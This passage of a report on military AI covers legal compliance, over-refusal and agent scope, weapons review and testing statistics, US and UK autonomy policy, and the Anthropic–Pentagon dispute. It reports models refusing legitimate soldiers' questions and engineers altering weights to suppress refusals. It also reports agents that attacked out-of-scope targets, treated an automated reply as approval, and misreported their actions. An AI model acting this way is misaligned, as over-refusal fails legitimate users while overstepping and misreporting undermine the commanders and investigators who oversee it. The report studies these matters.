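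An army may need a small model that can run on a laptop when the link to a data centre fails. To save memory, engineers often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision. At the strongest compression in the study, the compliance of the three small models fell by 62% to 76% from already low starting points, while the quality of their tactical decisions fell by 21% to 45%. If an army tests the original model but fields the compressed one, the fielded model may comply with the law much less than the tests indicated.

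These results need independent confirmation. Three of the tested models also judged the answers, so they may have favoured answers like their own. The paper also dates the tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. The large gap between big and small models is probably real, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### Refusing lawful requests

A soldier who finds an unfamiliar bomb beside a road may have to ask how it works in order to stay alive. A model that has learned to avoid the subject of bombs may refuse to answer. That refusal can lead to deaths, as can the opposite failure of helping with an unlawful order.

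FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often language models refuse legitimate military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a soldier might legitimately ask but a model might treat as unsafe, and the researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on them. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the questions and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. The highest refusal rate was 98.2%. Some models gave vague replies that avoided the question, in up to 21.3% of cases. Such a reply may be worse than an open refusal if the soldier mistakes it for an answer.

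The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so refusal rates for everyday military work would be much lower. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they argue for "zero refusals". Their test can't show whether this would be wise, because it contains only questions they consider legitimate, and a model that also helped with every war crime could get a perfect score.

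GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the veterans' questions, yet used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. A model that usually refuses to discuss violence can evidently still show little restraint in a conflict.

Telling a model who is asking may not stop it from refusing harmless requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that unverifiable claims of authority made four small models refuse such requests more often, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French. The paper predicts similar problems in military use. A model has good reason to ignore a claimed rank, since anyone could type one, but refusing an officer's harmless requests more often because she explains her job makes it less useful and no safer.

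Mistaken refusals can also outnumber justified ones, even in a fairly accurate model, when unlawful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an army sends a model 10,000 requests a day, ten of them unlawful, and the model refuses 98% of the unlawful requests and 5% of the lawful ones. Each day it would refuse about 10 unlawful requests and 500 lawful ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Officers who get fifty mistaken refusals for every justified one would soon ask for a model that never refuses.

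Engineers can remove most of a military model's refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues started with one that refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, almost exactly the same share as the public model it was built on, so its military training had barely changed how often it refused. They then altered its weights to suppress refusals. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its scores on other military tasks fell by only 2% on average. The altered model still refused 29% of the questions, and the researchers argue for deeper specialised training to reach zero.

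### Agents that exceed their authority

Refusals concern what a model will say. An agent is a model that can also use tools and take a series of steps by itself, so it could act outside its task. Preventing this would be vital for a military agent. If a commander asks it to plan attacks on one road, it should not start sending orders to drones over the next valley because it has found better targets there.

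Some commercial agents have exceeded their permitted scope in recent tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated computer network before its release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a cyberattack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did. When the testers rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the network were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside them.

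GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The measure that delegates discussed in Geneva would require a person to make or authorise any material change to a weapon's mission. An agent that accepted an automatic reply as authorisation would appear to follow that rule, although no person had approved the change.

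The testers had switched off filters that normally block such attacks, so ordinary users would face a lower risk. Their main caveat was that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The results could be too high if it treated the attacks as a harmless exercise, or too low if it acted more cautiously than usual. The institute considers it possible that the model would attempt the same attacks outside a simulation. The model attacked software rather than people, and nobody has shown that an agent in charge of drones would do the same. But the test does show that a more capable model does not necessarily obey limits better.

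OpenAI met a related problem in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. Misreporting would be especially harmful in an army, because commanders and investigators would rely on such reports to find out whether an agent had stayed within its orders.

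The persistence that makes an agent useful may also make it harder to keep within limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying in scope. Armies want autonomy largely for persistence, since a drone that stops its mission when it loses contact with its operator is of little use. Training that rewards an agent for overcoming obstacles may also teach it to treat limits as obstacles.

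TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The article covers the model's skill at cyberattacks and its safeguards against misuse, but not whether it follows its instructions any better than its predecessor.

### Whose values a military model should follow

Better training would not settle which values a model should respect. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about this choice. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see the dispute as centred on who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits of machines in war: the company that makes the model, the commander who uses it, or the law.

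A developer's values enter the model whether or not an army wants them, because the developer chooses the training examples, the raters and the principles. DeepSeek R1 refused about 26% of the veterans' questions and GPT-5.2 about 95%, although the law was the same for both. In Li and colleagues' test, the three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. The researchers attribute this difference to company policy on sensitive subjects, which is the most likely explanation.

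The best argument for letting the maker decide is that it may be the only party able to refuse when a government and its commanders agree to commit a crime. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and a soldier in a firefight can't appeal against their policy. Governments may also find it convenient to leave the matter to suppliers, though a state remains bound by IHL whatever its supplier has promised. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over reliance*, support considering IHL at the design stage but warn that states could rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

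A commander knows the circumstances and is responsible for the attack, and a plan that ignores her aims is useless to her. But a model that follows only her wishes would also help her plan a massacre, whereas the staff officers who would otherwise draft the orders could refuse.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* makes the law the standard for a model's conduct. This avoids the worst problems of both approaches, and enemies as well as allies have accepted much of the law. But the law does not settle every question, such as when civilian harm is "excessive", and governments interpret it differently. The United States holds that an army may attack an oil refinery because its exports pay for the enemy's war effort. Many US allies disagree. If these countries shared a model, someone would have to decide which interpretation to train it on.

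The most workable approach is for the law to set the outer limit and for the commander's aims to guide the model within it. Under military law in many countries, soldiers are expected to obey orders unless the orders are manifestly unlawful, and a model could follow a similar rule. It could refuse to plan an attack on people queuing for bread, explain its doubts about the refinery and refer the question to a military lawyer, and answer the soldier's question about the bomb. This would reduce mistaken refusals and still block the clearest crimes, provided that the model received the true facts. Even a model with excellent values can produce a lawful-looking plan to attack a school if a commander describes the school as a barracks.

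A model trained to refuse unlawful orders is also a weaker safeguard than people who refuse them. If a hundred officers receive an unlawful order, each decides separately, and whoever planned the crime can't be sure that all of them will obey. A hundred copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, and whoever controls the weights can change that decision for all the copies at once.

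## Testing and legal review before a weapon is used

Before first attacking with a weapon, an army that relies on the weapon's built-in limits needs evidence that they work. Engineers measure how often the weapon does something it should not, and lawyers decide whether and where the army may lawfully use a weapon that fails that often.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each of the protocol's more than 170 member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to weapons a state buys as well as those it develops, so a government that imports a drone can't rely solely on the seller's assurance that it is lawful. The protocol doesn't prescribe a method for the review, and no outside body checks the result.

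Reviewers usually check whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They also consider severe, lasting environmental damage, and some consider the Martens Clause. They assess the weapon in its normal, intended use, because someone could use almost any weapon to commit a crime.

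When a drone picks its own targets, its software does part of the work of telling military targets from civilians, which reviewers of a rifle can leave to the soldier who aims it. Reviewers of the drone therefore need to know how well the software does this and in which surroundings. The classifier in the earlier example mostly picked wrong targets on a road with ordinary traffic, but rarely did so when an armoured brigade was using the road. A lawyer could approve that drone for attacks on massed armour and forbid its use in ordinary traffic. Such conditions may protect civilians better than approving or rejecting the drone outright.

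Researchers usually count about twenty states or fewer that are known to conduct legal reviews of weapons systematically. Other states may conduct them in secret or not at all. Governments seldom publish the results, partly because a review can reveal what a weapon can do, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was careful or just a formality.

### Weapons that change after approval

The approval of one version of a drone's software is weak evidence about the next version. The software may change every few weeks, because developers have to retrain it as the enemy adopts new decoys and camouflage, whereas a rifle that passed its review in 1990 is still much the same. Retraining adjusts many of a classifier's weights at once, so a new version that recognises tanks under snow better may also mistake more tractors for tanks, and nobody can discover this by reading the code.

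A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to review, because its first mission might change the software that the lawyers approved. Two drones of the same model could start to behave differently after flying over different valleys. The simplest solution is to freeze the software at approval, use recordings from the field to train a new version away from the field, and test that version before loading it onto a weapon. This loses some of the speed that makes learning in the field attractive.

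A full legal review of every update would overwhelm a small team of lawyers, so a state needs a rule about which changes require one. A new class of target or a move from desert to towns clearly should require a full review, while a corrected map might need only a repeat of the safety tests. Retraining on new images is harder to judge because the weapon's purpose stays the same but it may make different mistakes.

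### What a run of successful tests can show

Suppose testers fly a drone past n civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. If the chance of a wrongful attack is p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could plausibly be, the testers look for the value that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

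because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 clean trials the bound is about 3%, so the drone might still attack one civilian vehicle in 33. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the testers need 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

That standard is less strict than it may seem. The six-hour search in the earlier example encountered about 120 civilian vehicles. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per vehicle, an army that flew a thousand such missions would still expect about 12 wrongful attacks.

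Few armies could afford 30,000 live trials for every version of a drone. At $10,000 per trial, they would cost $300 million per version. Running the software on recorded or simulated images is far cheaper, but a simulator may leave out dust on the lens or vibration from a damaged motor. Testers also need enough real flights to check that the simulator's predictions match what the drone does.

The formula applies only if testers vary the vehicles, angles, weather and backgrounds, and count as separate trials only the situations that really differ. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but if they all show the same tractor, they are worth little more as evidence than a single trial.

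The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. Suppose all 30,000 trials took place in summer, but in snow the drone attacks 5% of the civilian vehicles it meets. If a tenth of the civilian vehicles it meets are in snow, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, fifty times the bound the tests seemed to establish.

An enemy poses a different problem because he searches for failures on purpose. He can try patterns of paint until one makes the software overlook a tank, then paint every tank that way. A weakness that random tests would reveal once in 100,000 trials could then appear in every attack. Testers can hire a team to try to fool the weapon before the enemy does. This is valuable, but it finds examples of failure without measuring how often the weapon will fail. Even if the team finds nothing in a month, an army might still find a weakness in a year.

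### Who must approve an American weapon

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. For autonomous weapons, it adds a second process under Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through it.

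The Pentagon's updated directive bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the director of the Pentagon office that handled the update, stressed this to reporters and called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and called the directive an "inadequate response" to the weapons' dangers. These descriptions are compatible because the directive is a procedure for approving weapons, while its critics want a prohibition.

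The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons at two points:

| When | Who must approve | Some of what they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
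| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests covered realistic conditions, including enemy action; operators can understand the weapon; engineers can correct it quickly; the legal review is complete |

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if developers intend none of their modes to be autonomous.
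- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

Defensive weapons can be exempt from senior approval only if they attack equipment. A warship's missile-defence gun qualifies, but a sentry gun that fires at people needs approval even if a soldier supervises it. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review.

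The word "intended" widens the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Two drones could have identical cameras and computers, yet only the one whose developers intend it to be used in search mode would need approval. Under the Geneva definition, which depends on what a weapon can do, both might count as autonomous. Commanders who later want to use the other drone's search mode must first get the senior approvals, but this safeguard works only if they request them.

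The directive handles updates fairly well on paper. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes require tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. But the directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", and it requires evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. A team under pressure to release an update before the next enemy attack has a strong incentive to call the change small and avoid the senior review.

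The directive has a stricter definition of failure that includes failures caused by jamming, decoys and other enemy action, so a drone's makers cannot excuse an attack on a decoy by saying the enemy tricked it. However, officials only have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, and the directive gives no figure. Testers can calculate how many trials would demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but someone has to decide which rate is acceptable.

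The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so those duties appear to still apply. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain its reason and expected duration.

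Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though it notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. It knows of no report to the contrary, but the inference is weak because the directive lets officials approve such a weapon without announcing it.

### How Britain's policy differs

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires it to review new weapons. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham carry out the reviews. The ministry has published a description of their procedure but does not normally publish their conclusions.

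British policy appears firmer than American policy about which weapons are acceptable. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed creating or using weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. No American document of the same rank contains such a statement. But the ministry has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to adopt one when a House of Lords committee urged it to in December 2023.

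Engineers can therefore use the American policy to work out whether a drone needs senior approval, but they can't point to any drone it forbids. The British policy does treat some drones as unacceptable, but engineers would struggle to show which ones because human involvement "throughout" the lifecycle could mean an operator who watches each attack, or designers, testers and a commander who all finish their work before launch. The American approach is easier to audit, while the British one gives officials a clearer ground for refusing a weapon that has passed its tests.

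### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's order of June 2026 could change the American process considerably. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's use of AI, and it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that.

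The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, "rigorous" testing, and a test range dedicated to national security. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It does not order the Pentagon to test less, but the Pentagon has to decide which barriers are unnecessary, and someone trying to field a drone this year could see a second approval by three senior officials as one of them.

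A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians in countries that host US forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident, for example by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into attacking a friendly village.

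This is the senator's best argument, because it applies even to someone who cares only about military strength. It also shows why a low failure rate in ordinary tests offers limited reassurance. One wrongful attack in 10,000 may be tolerable if it happens at random, but much less so if an enemy can choose when and where. In the letter, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working to prevent civilian harm, and he requested answers by 26 June.

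It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has issued the revised directive. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. In early December, three months after the deadline, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons in detail without mentioning a new directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, since it approved its targeting doctrine that April without public disclosure, as NDTV reported. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may learn of a revision before the public does.

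### The Senate's draft defence bill

Some senators want to put the review into law, where a defence secretary could not remove it by rewriting a policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", whose meaning remains disputed, but would add more concrete requirements. Autonomous weapons would have to:

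- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

An inspector could check most of these requirements. The records would also help courts, since investigators could use them to find out why a drone had matched a bus to the profile of a tank. The requirements for supervision and intervention are harder to reconcile with current practice. A strict reading would rule out a drone that keeps searching after jamming has cut the link, while a stop button that works only until the jamming starts would be enough under a loose one.

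The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would help show how often operators stop a mistaken attack, and engineers could learn from the near misses without waiting for an attack that harms civilians.

Another rule would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. But in the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons in general.

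The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds, so the office could be unable to do most of this checking unless Congress also restores the money.

The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July. It leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House bill also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents, so some form of incident reporting seems the most likely of these measures to survive negotiations. The Senate's bill had stalled the week before, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democrats who blocked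 it cited military action against Iran and the overall level of spending.

Congress was still negotiating the final version of the bill on November 28, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections but do not take over until January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future "uncertain and politically complicated". If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends, the new members will have to start again.

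### An audit of ten AI projects

Rules about testing are of little use without the people responsible for applying them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this problem in its report *Artificial Intelligence* of 14 October 2026. The report covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for putting its ethical principles into practice, which applies to everything from image analysis to weapons. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

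The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the officials gave these answers:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles of Responsible AI.
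- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six who found risks may be the least worrying, because a team that looks for risks properly will usually find some. The answers about monitoring matter more, because tests only show how a weapon performs in the conditions its testers chose. Only monitoring can reveal that those conditions have changed, for example because snow has fallen or the enemy has repainted its equipment. The directive requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon is fielded.

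Ten projects out of 378 cannot show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The audit did not find that anyone had fielded an autonomous weapon without the required approvals.

Its findings about staff are firmer because they come from the Pentagon's own records. The division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks the Pentagon set itself in 2022 were incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the military solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the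 department told the auditors that closer collaboration might have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

The GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but it had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

### The case for fielding weapons sooner

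In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth argued that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The targeting doctrine approved that April similarly states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems, though it acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

Delaying a weapon can kill people. Suppose a new gun against small drones would save five soldiers a month. Six more months of tests would then lead to thirty more deaths, and would be worthwhile only if they prevented greater harm. A ministry will test for too long if it counts the people a faulty weapon might kill but not those who die because a weapon arrives late.

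This reasoning is strongest for defensive weapons, where the directive already accommodates it most. A supervised gun that shoots down drones over a base needs no senior review, and the waiver covers other emergencies. Removing the review is harder to justify for weapons that search for targets over a wide area, because an army can often use a piloted drone or missile while the review is under way.

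A better argument for speed in those cases is that armies learn by using weapons. CSIS points out that Russia learns from every engagement with its autonomous drones in Ukraine and concludes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". But Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment now in training and exercises and systematically evaluate where the software fails, rather than send untested weapons to war. That would mean more and earlier testing, which the directive already allows.

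Testing can also speed up adoption, because soldiers are slow to rely on a weapon they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Some of the delay may come from a shortage of people to do this work. Filling seven vacant posts would be a better way to reduce the delay than dropping an approval.

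An army can also field a weapon in stages, starting where a mistake would do little harm, such as against warships far from shipping lanes, and moving to harder settings as evidence accumulates. Real missions would test the weapon in ways no simulator can match, but only if someone finds out what each weapon hit. An army that launches drones beyond the range of its radio links will often not know.

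## Limits set by the companies that supply the AI

A company that supplies AI to a military may forbid some uses, even for a weapon that has passed every test and legal review. Few militaries can build large language models themselves, so most depend on a few suppliers. In 2026 a disagreement over two forbidden uses led the US government to blacklist Anthropic, and two courts then reached opposite results.

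### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

A company may sell a language model to an army on condition that nobody uses it to choose targets for drones that attack on their own. The condition usually appears in a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that the customer accepts as part of the contract. The company can look for breaches on its commercial service and suspend the customer, but it may have no way of knowing what anyone asks the model on a classified network.

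Anthropic makes versions of its Claude models for national security work, called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon itself. Drones might already have attacked by the time it could go to court or withhold its next model.

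The commercial version of Claude also runs with monitoring software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The software on Claude Gov only records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't block anything.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model last longer, because they work without any link to the company. But they are less precise than a contract. A model asked to rank twenty vehicles by military value can't tell whether the list is for a pilot or an autonomous drone. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, so the Pentagon can look for unwanted refusals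 in advance. After approval the model stays the same, and Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off.

A supplier can also choose where its model runs. If it offers the model only through data centres and never provides a copy that can run on a drone, a drone that loses its radio link can't use the model. This limit doesn't depend on the customer keeping a promise. However, the model could still pick the targets before launch, or direct the drones for as long as the link works.

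### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified US networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

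That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform on which Anthropic would offer Claude. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include such a clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons and to surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was to gaps in the law. Software can combine records that officials may lawfully obtain one by one into detailed profiles of millions of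 people, and legislators did not write existing law with that in mind. A better model would therefore weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the one to surveillance.

Public evidence gives the reliability argument some support. In the test by Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best record of any model, yet 8% of its decisions broke the law of war. The test covered written plans, so it can't show how often a weapon that relied on Claude would attack the wrong target.

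Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude endangers national security, while using the Act implies that Claude is essential to it.

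Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, while accepting that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

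The Pentagon's case rested largely on a fear that Claude would fail during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. If his account is right, this is the best evidence for the Pentagon's complaint, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. But the procedure would have applied only to the two prohibited uses.

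Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to the conservative news site RedState. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government has not shown that anyone at the company tried to stop it.

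### Two laws and two rulings

The laws Hegseth used have similar wording, but their differences turned out to matter. Challenges under them also go to different courts. A company excluded under Section 4713 can petition the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
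|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

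In California, Judge Rita Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as planting malicious code. A company that openly insists on its contract terms is not acting covertly, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier instead. She found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

The government had changed its account of the danger during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. His declaration a week later omitted that claim, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

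The official justification was also thin. It was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that officials had met the legal requirement to consider milder measures. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

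Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It gave more weight to the military's choice of AI during an active conflict than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

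Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, as Section 4713 uses the term, by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting subversive or deceptive interference and that a company is neither subversive nor deceptive when it openly enforces known restrictions on its own product.

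On the majority's reading, every major developer manipulates its products, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Henderson's reading avoids this odd result. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has argued the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That somewhat overstates the problem, because the secretary must also find that excluding a company is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if judges defer to those findings, a supplier's protection depends mostly on the secretary's restraint.

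The majority's reasoning also doesn't quite fit the dispute. The two prohibitions were contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce on classified networks, but the court's theory of manipulation concerns training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The judges relied on the company's role in training the model, the possibility of future updates, and earlier refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. The ruling therefore creates a legal risk for suppliers that train their models to refuse certain requests. Such training is one of the few limits that still work when a supplier can no longer see how the customer uses the model.

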